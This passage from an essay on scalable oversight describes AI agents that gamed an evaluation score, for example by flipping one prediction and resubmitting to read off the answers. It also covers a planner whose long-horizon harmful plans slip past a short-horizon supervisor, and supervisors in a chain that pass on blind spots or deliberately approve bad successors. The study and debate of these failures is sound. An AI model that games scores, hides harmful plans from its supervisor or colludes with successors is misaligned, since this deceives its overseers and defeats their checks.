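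The last trick needs only the score. An agent submits its predictions, changes one from "A" to "B", and submits them again. If the score rises, the correct answer is B. The agents used this on the five examples they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to prevent them.

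Wen, Qiu and colleagues then used Anthropic's production training system to try one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had scored 0.78 on the small models, but here it improved the result by only half a point, a difference small enough to be chance. The team suspects that it didn't adapt the method well enough, since it tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's opinions. It also notes that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

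The results fit Carlsmith's expectation that AI can make fast progress where people have a precise score. But the score rose for cheating as well as for good ideas, so such a score isn't enough by itself. The researchers could recognise the cheating because they understood what the agents had done. Understanding and verifying the agents' methods also took them far less time than inventing the methods would have, as Leike, a co-author, had claimed for research in general.

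Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect that if developers reward only results, AI systems will eventually produce "alien science", ideas that people find hard to verify. One method chose training examples partly by how well the weak model's labels matched patterns inside the strong model. It already struck them as alien, though they could still explain it. They suggest training future systems to keep their methods understandable. Without an explanation, people would have to rely on the method's score and on tests with new data.

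### Supervisors that improve with their systems

Developers could try to keep the capability gap between the supervisor and the system small through nested oversight, in which each checked system helps people check the next. Christiano is most hopeful about training with a scoring method that becomes more intelligent along with the system it evaluates.

To see the case for this approach, suppose people have built a system twice as capable as themselves and want to align one that is four times as capable. If they can trust the system they have, its help will improve their chances. If they can't, they have already failed at the easier task of aligning that system, and more research by people alone would probably not have saved them. This argument does not cover the case where an honest and useful system is wrong about something important and nobody notices.

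Yudkowsky also doubts that the steps will stay small. He thinks a rapid gain in ability could undermine many safety measures at once, and that some dangerous behaviour will appear only in systems that are already dangerous. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as abilities gradually increase, and thinks they can study deception in weaker models. The agents that gamed Anthropic's score partly support Christiano, because people saw this behaviour while it was still fairly harmless, but they don't show that every important problem will appear as early.

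Another AI researcher raised a more specific worry with Christiano in 2022. Suppose an AI supervisor can judge the consequences of plans up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid plans that cause harm within that time. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead. It proposes a plan that looks fine for the first day but is disastrous after five years, and the supervisor approves it.

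Christiano asked how the planner would have learned to plan so far ahead without ever carrying out a plan that long. It might, for example, have learned to predict one step at a time and repeat this many times. Whatever the answer, he saw no reason the supervisor couldn't learn the same way. In his proposal, the planner and the supervisor are parts of a single model and receive the same data. Training rewards the planner for good plans and the supervisor for accurate answers about them, as judged by people with AI assistance.

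The other researcher thought that the planner might learn from acting in the world and using tools, so that some of its reasoning would happen outside the model. Christiano answered that the supervisor would get the same results. If the planner used a calculator, both would get the number, and the supervisor could score the step badly if it seemed risky. But he agreed that a model with even a pencil and paper can reason in ways that the model alone can't. In principle, the two together could work out how to take power from people without the model representing that fact internally.

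Sharing a model can give the supervisor the planner's abilities, but it doesn't ensure that the supervisor uses the planner's knowledge when answering questions. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano has focused his research on. The supervisor may also share the planner's mistakes. If the planner wrongly treats display names as unique to each customer of the mail program, the supervisor probably does too.

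### Errors passed up the chain

A mistake can spread further when each supervisor helps to train or approve the next. Engels and colleagues modelled a chain of guards and attackers, and assumed that success at one step produced a fully trustworthy supervisor for the next. A more realistic model would let a supervisor be mostly right but pass on its blind spots.

Suppose the first supervisor misses 2% of the kinds of fault that matter. Each later supervisor inherits its predecessor's blind spots and also misses 5% of the kinds of fault its predecessor could catch. After each step, people use an independent test, such as a set of problems with known answers, to find and repair some of the new supervisor's blind spots. The table shows the share of these kinds of fault that each supervisor misses.

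| Blind spots repaired after each step | At the start | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | 24% | 41% |
| 20% | 2% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |

Without independent tests, blind spots accumulate even though each supervisor is only slightly worse than the one before. If the tests repair half of them each time, the share levels off below 5%. These numbers are invented, and real supervisors might also recover some of what their predecessors missed, as strong models trained on weak labels sometimes do. But the tests have to come from outside the chain, because asking an earlier supervisor wouldn't reveal a blind spot that the later one had inherited from it.

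Independent tests also become harder to make as the systems improve. People can write problems with known answers for a system slightly better than they are. For some tasks they can also use experiments or machine-checked proofs, but for conceptual research they may have neither. If they run out of good tests after five steps, the blind spots begin to accumulate again, and all the supervisors may still agree that nothing is wrong.

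A supervisor that deliberately passes bad work would be more dangerous than one with blind spots. It could approve a successor that shared its aims, and that successor could do the same. A single false acceptance early in the chain might then make every later check falsely reassuring. If people discovered it, they would have to re-examine every system approved since then, starting with the last supervisor they had good independent reasons to trust.
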